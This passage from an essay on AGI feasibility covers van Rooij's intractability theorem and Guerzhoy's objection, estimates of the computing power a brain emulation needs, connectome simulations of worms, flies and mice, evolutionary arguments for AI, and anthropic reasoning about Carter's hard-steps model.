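Their proof translates another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, into Ingenia's. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone can draw samples that pair a string x of n digits with a single digit y. They are guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts y from x every time or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and they must decide which. This is difficult because a well-hidden pattern looks just like noise, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

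The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose some learning method solves AI-by-Learning tractably.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and give the method its samples, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly no short program can beat a coin toss.
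5. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So there is no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the time and data needed will become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. They add that dividing the work won't help. If engineers could tractably build language, reasoning and perception separately and then tractably join them, they could tractably build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

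### Human behaviour or any behaviour?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy says he thinks the proof fails at step 2 because it uses one symbol for two different things. The examples come from human beings in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof they can come from any source that a fast process could imitate. A learning method might work very well on human behaviour but fail completely on Hirahara's puzzles, which is the task step 2 gives it.

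The proof is valid if AI-by-Learning means learning any such pattern whatsoever. But then it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof doesn't rely on anything specific to people. Someone could replace "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, and the same proof would show that learning to label them is intractable. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would also apply to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is trivial.

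Similarly, three-colouring a map is NP-hard in general, but a child can colour the states of Australia in a minute. Showing that a particular map is hard to colour requires an argument about that map. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method that suits this structure might need far fewer examples. Ingenia's ideal conditions make the task easier in some ways, but ignoring this structure may make it harder. Guerzhoy therefore denies that the theorem gives a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

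One possible defence is that human behaviour includes some of the hard patterns. People can carry out many procedures with pencil and paper, including encryption. If a woman encrypts messages with a random secret key that she uses only once, no learner can predict the results without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't a natural or interesting learning problem. An AGI wouldn't have to solve it either. To match the woman's ability, it would have to encrypt a message when given a key, which ordinary computers already do.

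Van Rooij and several colleagues had already responded to a similar complaint about an earlier theorem. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2019), they agreed that the hard cases might never arise in practice, but said that a good theory should then specify which features of the world exclude them. That is a fair thing to ask of a theory of the mind, but engineers can build systems without such a theory, as they did with language models.

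Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. If he is right about the gap in the proof, the theorem leaves open whether AGI is feasible.

### Decoys

Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem as an established result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, without discussing his objection. They wrote that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" by machine learning. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the article, van Rooij said that technology companies "won't even be able to get close", however much they spend.

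They regard existing AI systems as "decoys" that can trick people into thinking they are like human minds, though careful tests can show that they are not. In a footnote to their preprint, they accept that a system may mimic people on clearly bounded tasks. They also wrote in the preprint that decoys "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition reliably, but softened this to "cannot realistically" in the published version.

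This is hard to reconcile with the theorem's low standard, which is only that a system do better than chance. Suppose a situation is a typed question and a behaviour is any string of 100 letters and spaces. There are about 10¹⁴³ such strings, nearly all gibberish, so the chance of randomly picking something a person might say is practically zero. Today's chatbots give a sensible answer most of the time. Yet van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even this standard. They cite studies in which AI systems made errors that people wouldn't make, but a system can make many such errors and still do far better than chance.

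They could reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations grow longer and more complicated, and that chatbots will eventually break down. That may happen, but the systems of late 2026 can work through documents hundreds of pages long. If performance were going to fall to the level of blind guessing, one would expect some sign of it by now.

The theorem also concerns a different goal from AGI as defined here. Ingenia's program has to do what a person might do, whereas an AGI has to do the job at least as well as a person. A chess program that finds moves no human would consider fails at Ingenia's task but can still play chess well. Similarly, a decoy could fail at Ingenia's task and still be an AGI.

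The idea of a decoy is more useful as a warning to psychologists. Van Rooij and Guest compare a digital clock with an analogue one. Both tell the time, and a researcher could find correlations between their parts, but they work completely differently. A psychologist who runs experiments on a language model instead of human volunteers could easily learn something about the model that isn't true of people.

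### Did evolution solve an intractable problem?

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses the existence of human minds against arguments from intractability in general. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that can talk. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproven, than to believe that such an unlikely event occurred.

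His reply to the Ingenia Theorem suggests the less dramatic explanation that producing a talking creature is not one of the hard cases.

The example of human minds doesn't directly refute the theorem, because evolution didn't have to solve Ingenia's problem. Ingenia starts with records of what people do and has to find a program that fits them. Evolution's task was easier because there were no records to match. Some creatures left more descendants than others, and whatever those descendants ended up doing counts as human behaviour.

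Evolution also had about four billion years, but time alone does not explain its success. Suppose, generously, that 10³⁰ microbes were alive at any time and that each divided once a day. That makes roughly 10⁴² trials, enough to try every setting of a lock with 140 on-off switches. The human genome has about three billion letters, so blind search could not have found it in any realistic amount of time. Evolution must have been able to progress in small steps.

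Rich and colleagues argue that limits on computation also apply to evolution. Psychologists have proposed that evolution gave people simple rules of thumb, or many specialised mental modules, that let them cope with a world too complicated to analyse fully. Rich and colleagues proved that finding a good set of rules or modules for a given environment is itself NP-hard. Random mutation and selection can't get around this, since randomised methods seem to face the same limits as other kinds of computation.

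Gradual change doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* considers an environment that changes by one small feature at a time, where a suitable set of rules always exists. Adapting the old set to the new environment is still NP-hard, because a small change in the environment can require a complete reorganisation of the rules. The paper also rejects luck as an explanation, just as anyone who saw a coin land tails a hundred times in a row would suspect that the coin was biased.

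These proofs also concern the worst case, which evidently didn't occur, since people did evolve. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world must be "friendly", meaning that it tends to present solvable tasks. They offer this as a direction for research, not an explanation. But if the world was friendly enough for evolution to produce minds, and for those minds to cope, the intractability of the general problem gives little reason to think that engineers must fail. The world might still be less friendly to engineers, who use different methods and have much less time.

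Children are a closer match for Ingenia than evolution is. A girl who grows up in Lisbon learns Portuguese and local manners in a few years, from a modest number of examples. She would have learned Japanese if she had grown up in Osaka. Evolution gave her a large head start by shaping the brain she was born with, and nobody knows how hard it would be to give a machine an equally good head start. But the theorem is supposed to cover every learning method, including those with a head start.

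### How much computing does a brain need?

Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do. Someone who could also examine their brains would have much more information, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Chalmers's emulation argument relies on this approach, and the resources this takes depend mainly on how detailed the copy of the brain must be.

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at several levels of detail. The last column of the table shows how long El Capitan, the world's fastest ranked supercomputer in November 2025, would take to simulate one second of brain activity if it could run the simulation at its full speed of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

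| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s for real time | One second on El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | under a thousandth of a second |
| Each neuron's electrical pulses | 10¹⁸ | about half a second |
| Currents in each part of each neuron | 10²² | an hour and a half |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | two months |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10²⁶ | nearly two years |
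| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 18 years |
| Where in the cell the complexes are | 10³⁰ | 18,000 years |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 10¹⁷ years |

Sandberg and Bostrom polled the experts at a workshop, and most thought the right level lay between the second row and the fourth. A single supercomputer is fast enough for the second row. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips, each running at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, for a total of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is still a hundred times too slow for the third row and a hundred thousand times too slow for the fourth.

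In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith instead asked how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks equally well, whether or not the program worked like a brain. One of his methods counts signals. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 pulses per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOPs to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total.

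Another of his methods starts from energy. By a principle of physics due to Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information at temperature T uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 20 watts, the brain can therefore erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to match it, the brain's maximum rate of bit erasure is also a ceiling on the FLOP/s required. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. One modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He added that matching the brain would also require the right software, which might be very hard to create.

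His estimates suggest that a lack of computing power is probably not what puts AGI out of reach, if anything does. The estimates are fairly uncertain, because nobody knows how much of what happens in a synapse matters to thought.

### From a worm to a mouse

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows that computing power is of little help without knowledge of how a nervous system works. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Simulating the currents in each part of those neurons would take about 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, based on Sandberg and Bostrom's figure, and a single AI chip can supply that. Yet forty years later, no program reliably does what a living worm does.

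Researchers have produced partial models. In 2024, a group in Beijing simulated 136 of the worm's neurons and connected them to a virtual body, which wriggled towards food much as a worm does. The map didn't include the strengths of the connections, so the group had to tune them.

The next big advance came in October 2024, when the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult female fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple working model. Every neuron in the model follows the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. Besides the wiring, they used only the chemical each neuron releases, which indicates whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, the signal spread to the motor neurons that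 extend the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicted which neurons in between take part, and many of these predictions held up in experiments on living flies.

It is impressive that such a crude model works at all, and its success suggests that wiring alone determines much of what a fly's brain does. But Shiu and colleagues tested it mainly on feeding and grooming, which are close to reflexes. The model's neurons are silent until somebody stimulates them, and the model can't learn.

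In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Ready-made controllers moved the legs, so the brain model mostly selected and steered movements. This is some way from an emulation of a fly, because a real fly also courts, fights, sleeps and remembers which smells came before an electric shock.

Mammal brains are far harder to map. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the cells' activity with their connections. The images took up about 1.6 petabytes. A human brain of 1,260 cubic centimetres has 1.26 million times the volume of the mouse sample,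 so imaging it the same way would produce about 2 million petabytes.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. It puts the cost of mapping at about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm mapped and roughly $100 for recent projects. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. That is more than anyone will spend, but another fall of the same proportion would bring the cost to about $50 billion, an amount governments have spent on other large projects. According to the report, a lack of data, especially recordings of neural activity, is a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power.

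A simulation from November 2025 supports this. A team led by the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each second of activity took about half a minute to compute. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the team filled in the wiring from general information about how different types of cell connect.

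### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram of a brain shows which neurons connect to which others, and roughly how many synapses they share. It doesn't directly show how strong each synapse is, how readily each neuron fires, or how experience changes them. Someone who had only the diagram of a woman's brain might therefore know very little about what she had learned.

It also misses signals that don't travel along the wires. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the neurons of living worms one at a time and measured how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. Eve Marder and others have shown that a group of about thirty neurons in a crab's or lobster's gut produces quite different rhythms depending on which of these kinds of chemicals surround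 it, although the wiring stays the same.

Training the model can supply missing numbers. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this in 2024 for part of the fly's visual system. They fixed the connections according to the wiring diagram, left synapse strengths and neuron properties open, and trained the network to detect motion in videos. The wiring and the task were enough to recover much of the missing information. The simulated neurons responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies, even though the researchers hadn't trained the network on recordings from any of them.

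This might not work so well for a human brain, because nobody can describe its job as simply as "detect motion". But a builder who wants only the brain's abilities doesn't need the exact values found in one person's brain. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified circuit from the same gut neurons, each with different settings. More than 400,000 of them, about 2%, produced something like the natural rhythm, and some of these had very different settings. If brains are like this, a great many combinations of settings would work, and a search has to find only one.

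## If evolution produced intelligence, does it follow that engineers can?

Evolution has already found a brain that works, with nobody guiding the search. Chalmers builds a second argument for AI on this fact:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI (before long).
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long).

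Chalmers reasons that if a process without foresight could produce intelligence, people, who can plan, should in principle be able to do it much faster. He acknowledges that evolution might have needed supernatural help, a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To make these objections explicit, he adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who thinks evolution relied on extraordinary luck now has to reject the first. Chalmers still finds the first premise plausible, but it is surprisingly hard to tell how lucky evolution was.

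### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this reasoning. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
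4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level AI before long.

Nothing in biology supports step 3, which depends on how good engineers are. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need the argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution can't.

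There is some reason to think engineers can. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for modern civilisation. Shulman treats evolution's success at a task as an upper bound on the task's difficulty. People have theories and foresight, but evolution has had far larger populations and far more time, so the human advantage may vary a lot from problem to problem.

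The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two steps but has engineers use evolution's method. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that tests many variants of a design, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats the process. If computers could soon run as much selection as our ancestors went through, engineers could produce intelligence the same way, without understanding how it works. This version needs a premise about computing power instead of one about engineers' ingenuity.

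### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate the evolution of intelligence. They assumed that engineers could skip most of the history of life. For example, computers run on electricity, so engineers wouldn't need to recreate the chemistry that powers a cell. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so they counted only the neurons that animals have had since then.

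Most of these neurons were in insects. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. (Before farming, all the human brains in the world contained fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, less than a ten-millionth of the total.)

Fitting a billion years of this into one year means running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than in life, so the computing power required is

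10²⁵ × 10⁹ × (FLOP/s to simulate one neuron in real time)

A very simple model of a neuron uses about 1,000 FLOP/s, which gives a total of 10³⁷ FLOP/s. The most detailed model Shulman and Bostrom considered uses about 10¹⁰, which gives 10⁴⁴. A model that lumps neurons together might need a thousandth as much as the simple one, which gives 10³⁴. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The lower end is a thousand times lower than their own figures imply, but the estimate is so uncertain that this hardly matters.

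LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that topped the November 2026 ranking of supercomputers, ran at about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Even at the 10³¹ figure, it would need about 4.5 trillion years to finish, more than three hundred times the age of the universe.

The world's AI chips are much faster in total. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates they are equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, that is 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. Even if they did nothing else, they would need about 670 million years at the lowest estimate, not much less than evolution took.

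Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's inefficiencies, though. Shulman and Bostrom suggest several savings:

- Natural selection doesn't aim at intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a deadly environment few animals live long enough for learning to pay off. Engineers could select for intelligence directly.
- Much of evolution's effort goes into other things, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
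- Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A program could learn to avoid them.
- A species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. Engineers could notice this and change the conditions, or set a series of gradually harder tests.
- Testing an animal's abilities might take far less computing than simulating its brain throughout its life.

The estimate leaves out bodies and surroundings, so the computation required may also be higher. Simulating a world down to its smallest particles would take far too much computing power. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would have to evolve in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism is necessary, because an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of the ancestral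 one.

They couldn't estimate how much less computation would be needed. They wrote that the amount might fall by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The table shows how long all the world's AI chips would take in each case.

| FLOP/s to finish in a year | No savings | 10⁵ times cheaper | 10¹⁰ times cheaper | 10²⁵ times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 670 million years | 6,700 years | 24 days | under a second |
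| 10³⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁴ years | 7 billion years | 67,000 years | under a second |
| 10⁴⁴ | 7 × 10²¹ years | 7 × 10¹⁶ years | 670 billion years | 6 hours |

With answers that range from under a second to many times the age of the universe, the argument from evolutionary algorithms can't show that AGI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubted that the savings would be large enough. (The forecaster Ajeya Cotra later used a similar calculation as one of her biological anchors.)

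Engineers have made a great deal of progress without rerunning evolution. In a year, all the chips in Epoch AI's estimate would perform about 5 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly a billionth of the lowest estimate for rerunning evolution. Today's language models therefore took far less computation to train than rerunning evolution would. But they learned from text that people wrote, so they benefited from intelligence that evolution had already produced. Their training doesn't show how much computation engineers would have needed to produce intelligence in a world that had never contained any.

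### Would we notice if evolution had been lucky?

Both arguments assume that it wasn't hard for evolution to produce intelligence. It may seem obvious that the human case supports this, since life on Earth had one planet to work with and succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to compare two hypotheses:

- **Non-hard Intelligence:** many simple designs for intelligence exist, and a smooth path of small improvements leads to them from the first nervous systems. Most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence.
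- **Hard Intelligence:** workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence.

If Hard Intelligence is true, intelligent life evolves on very few of the planets that have life. But anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, whether Hard Intelligence or Non-hard Intelligence is true. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only observe cases that produced them.

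Shulman illustrates the effect by comparing intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins find their way by echoes, but people could easily have evolved on a planet where no animal did. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect not to find any, so finding it is good evidence that it isn't that hard. But we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so finding it here is much weaker evidence, and possibly none, that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve.

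The effect also weakens the case that Guerzhoy and van Rooij's group made against luck, including the comparison with a coin that keeps landing tails. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin a hundred times for each of 10⁴⁰ sleepers, and a sleeper wakes only if every toss lands tails. About eight billion would wake. They would all see a hundred tails in a row, and anyone who inferred that the coin was biased would be wrong.

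Hard Intelligence is a serious alternative only if the universe is vastly bigger than the part astronomers can see, which contains perhaps 10²⁴ stars. If there were no other stars for life to evolve around, the hypothesis would imply that intelligent life almost certainly evolved nowhere, and our existence would be excellent evidence against it. Many cosmologists think the universe may be vastly bigger than the visible part, and may even be infinite.

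### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom discuss two principles:

- The **Self-Sampling Assumption** is that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. It might be all humans, for example, or all intelligent beings that evolved.
- The **Self-Indication Assumption** is that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things being equal.

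They introduce the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and then discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 10 in 1,000 chance if it landed tails. Your room number is therefore a hundred times as likely on heads, and the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

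If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, you start by favouring tails by a hundred to one, because tails produces a hundred times as many people. Your room number is then evidence for heads by a factor of a hundred, so you end up at even odds.

| | Probability of heads before you see the number | Probability of heads after you see it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling alone | 50% | 99% |
| Self-Sampling with Self-Indication | 1% | 50% |

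We can apply this to evolution, starting with Hard and Non-hard Intelligence equally likely. If your reference class is all intelligent beings that evolved, then on either hypothesis every one of them comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. The Self-Sampling Assumption alone therefore leaves the two hypotheses equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption makes Non-hard Intelligence about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because Non-hard Intelligence implies that about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets have observers like us. Hardly any evidence could outweigh this. Even if everything else favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds against it would still be about 10⁹⁷⁶ to one. Shulman and Bostrom say that someone who accepts the assumption should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

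The assumption doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's life, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. If it were common and spread between the stars, another species might have settled the Earth before humans could evolve. With these adjustments, the assumption allows the evolution of intelligence to be somewhat hard, but nowhere near as hard as one success in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets.

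### Is the rescue too cheap?

The Self-Indication Assumption rescues the evolutionary argument with almost no evidence from biology, and many people distrust it for that reason. Bostrom had earlier illustrated this worry with a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies that the universe contains a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because that theory is already a trillion times as likely to be true. Shulman and Bostrom describe an even stranger consequence. Under the assumption, if you think there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like you, you must be certain that it does.

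The Self-Indication Assumption has a natural motivation, which Shulman illustrates with a radio show. The host flips a coin, then phones one random listener if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails is more likely. Defenders think that existing is like getting the call. Critics can reply that a listener who isn't called can notice that, whereas nobody can notice failing to exist. Much of their disagreement is about whether this difference matters.

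The Self-Sampling Assumption has an awkward consequence of its own, the Doomsday Argument, according to which our place in the order of human births means that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. The assumption also depends on the choice of reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. In God's Coin Toss, if your reference class contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, your room number is no evidence about how the coin landed.

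Neither principle is well enough established to settle how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The details of evolutionary history matter most to people who reject the Self-Indication Assumption, and some of those details are unaffected by the selection effect.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that everything necessary for human intelligence happened at least once, but not that any of it happened twice or that other lineages produced clever animals. When unrelated lineages independently develop the same ability, which biologists call convergent evolution, the ability probably isn't very hard to evolve.

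The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny, worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The lineages of crows and people separated about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem comparable to the great apes in some respects.

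Suppose that only one planet in a million got from such worms to animals as clever as these. We would still find that it had happened among our own ancestors, because otherwise we wouldn't be here. But it would be very unlikely to have also happened among the ancestors of octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count these animals as evidence that this stage of evolution was not extremely hard.

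This evidence has important limits. The brains of octopuses and crows may work in ways that could never develop into anything like human intelligence, just as improving a chess program's play can't turn it into a general problem-solver. These animals also inherited important features that we share, including neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Some shared features could be hard to recognise. Eyes developed in many lineages and look very different, but they all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which their common ancestor already had. An obscure feature of the ancient worm might similarly have made later intelligence possible, and might have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

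The largest gap in the evidence concerns the step from clever animals to people. No other lineage has clearly produced human-level intelligence, which might mean that this step is very hard. But the first species to take it may also prevent others from following. People have caused many extinctions and now occupy the niche that another tool-making species would need, so the first species to reach human-level intelligence might find itself alone even if the step is easy.

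### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution provides more evidence. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to appear on Earth is within a factor of about two of the total time Earth stays habitable. This similarity is surprising because life's chemistry and the Sun's lifespan have no obvious connection.

Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve if a planet stayed habitable forever. If this time were much shorter than the Sun's lifespan, he argued, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a strange coincidence if the two were about equal. He concluded that the typical time is probably far longer than the Sun's lifespan, so intelligence almost never appears in time, and tends to appear late on the rare planets where it does.

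Carter suggested that most of the delay comes from a few "hard steps". In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he updated his estimate of their number and described a hard step as one "against the odds within the allowed time".

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the idea with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks, in order, by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Most attempts fail, but suppose we hear only about the successes. In one successful run, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The fifth lock is a hundred times harder than the third, but we couldn't tell this from the times. Even a lock that takes a million years to open on average would take only about a quarter of an hour in the successful runs.

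The mathematics is fairly simple. Suppose that the path to intelligence contains n hard steps in a fixed order, and that a planet is habitable for a time tₕ. Once the earlier steps are complete, step i has a very small, constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time. The probability density for completing the steps at some particular set of times is then approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ

No times appear in this product, so every possible timetable is about equally likely. On the lucky planets, the steps therefore fall like n points that someone has dropped at random on a line of length tₕ. On average, such points divide the line into n + 1 equal parts, so the average time of the mth step is

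⟨tₘ⟩ = m tₕ / (n + 1)

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives this formula and stresses that individual planets may depart from it considerably.

This example uses the five candidate steps that appear most often in the literature and assumes that the Earth is habitable for 5.6 billion years in total. The average gap is then 5.6 / 6, or about 0.93 billion years. The table compares the predictions with rough dates for the earliest evidence of each step, in billions of years after the Earth formed.

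| Step | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 1.9 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| Complex cells, like those of plants and animals | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Animals | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Humans | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Some researchers, including Hanson and Watson, have counted events as hard steps only if they are evenly spaced, which makes the popular candidates more likely to show that pattern. The dates are also uncertain, and researchers have proposed many other lists of steps.

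The model does limit the number of hard steps. Among planets that complete all n steps, the fraction that finish within the first 80% of the habitable period, as the Earth did, is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty, and about two in ten billion for a hundred. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. Carter originally proposed only one or two, because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for about 10 billion years. Under later estimates of 5 to 6 billion years, humans appeared closer to the end of the period, which allows for more steps.

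But the model gives almost no information about how hard each step was. A step that would typically take 20 billion years leaves the same pattern as one that would take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years, and a single step as unlikely as the second would be enough to make Hard Intelligence true. The timing also can't reveal a step that happened quickly but nearly always went wrong. For example, nervous systems might appear on most planets, but usually in a form that can't develop into a human-like brain and that prevents better forms from taking over.

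The most useful result for AI is that our ancestors are very unlikely to have passed two hard steps since they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees about six million years ago, though one is still possible. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. With five hard steps, the chance that the last two would fall within six million years of each other is about one in 200.

Shulman points out that hard steps in the distant past may not matter to engineers, who already have computers and don't need to design an animal's body. He makes an exception for an early neuron design that happened to scale up well. If finding such a design was the hard part, an AI as capable as a mouse or a chimpanzee might come only shortly before one as capable as a person.

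### Did intelligence have to wait for oxygen?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter wrote that he could think of no particular reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues think the obvious reason is that Earth was unfit for people for most of its history.

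By one estimate, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after about 91% of the Earth's history. Open fires need even more, nearly 88% of today's level. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen than people do, but they couldn't have evolved in the almost oxygen-free air of the Earth's first two billion years. If each step followed fairly soon after conditions allowed it, people arrived late because the Earth changed slowly, and luck played little part.

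Mills and colleagues also have to explain why the proposed hard steps seem to have happened only once. They suggest that some may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. They give the example of the amoeba *Paulinella*, whose ancestors captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into something like the chloroplasts of plants. Biologists had widely thought this kind of capture happened only once, more than a billion years ago, but *Paulinella* did it separately, about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out in the distant past, we would probably never have learned about them.

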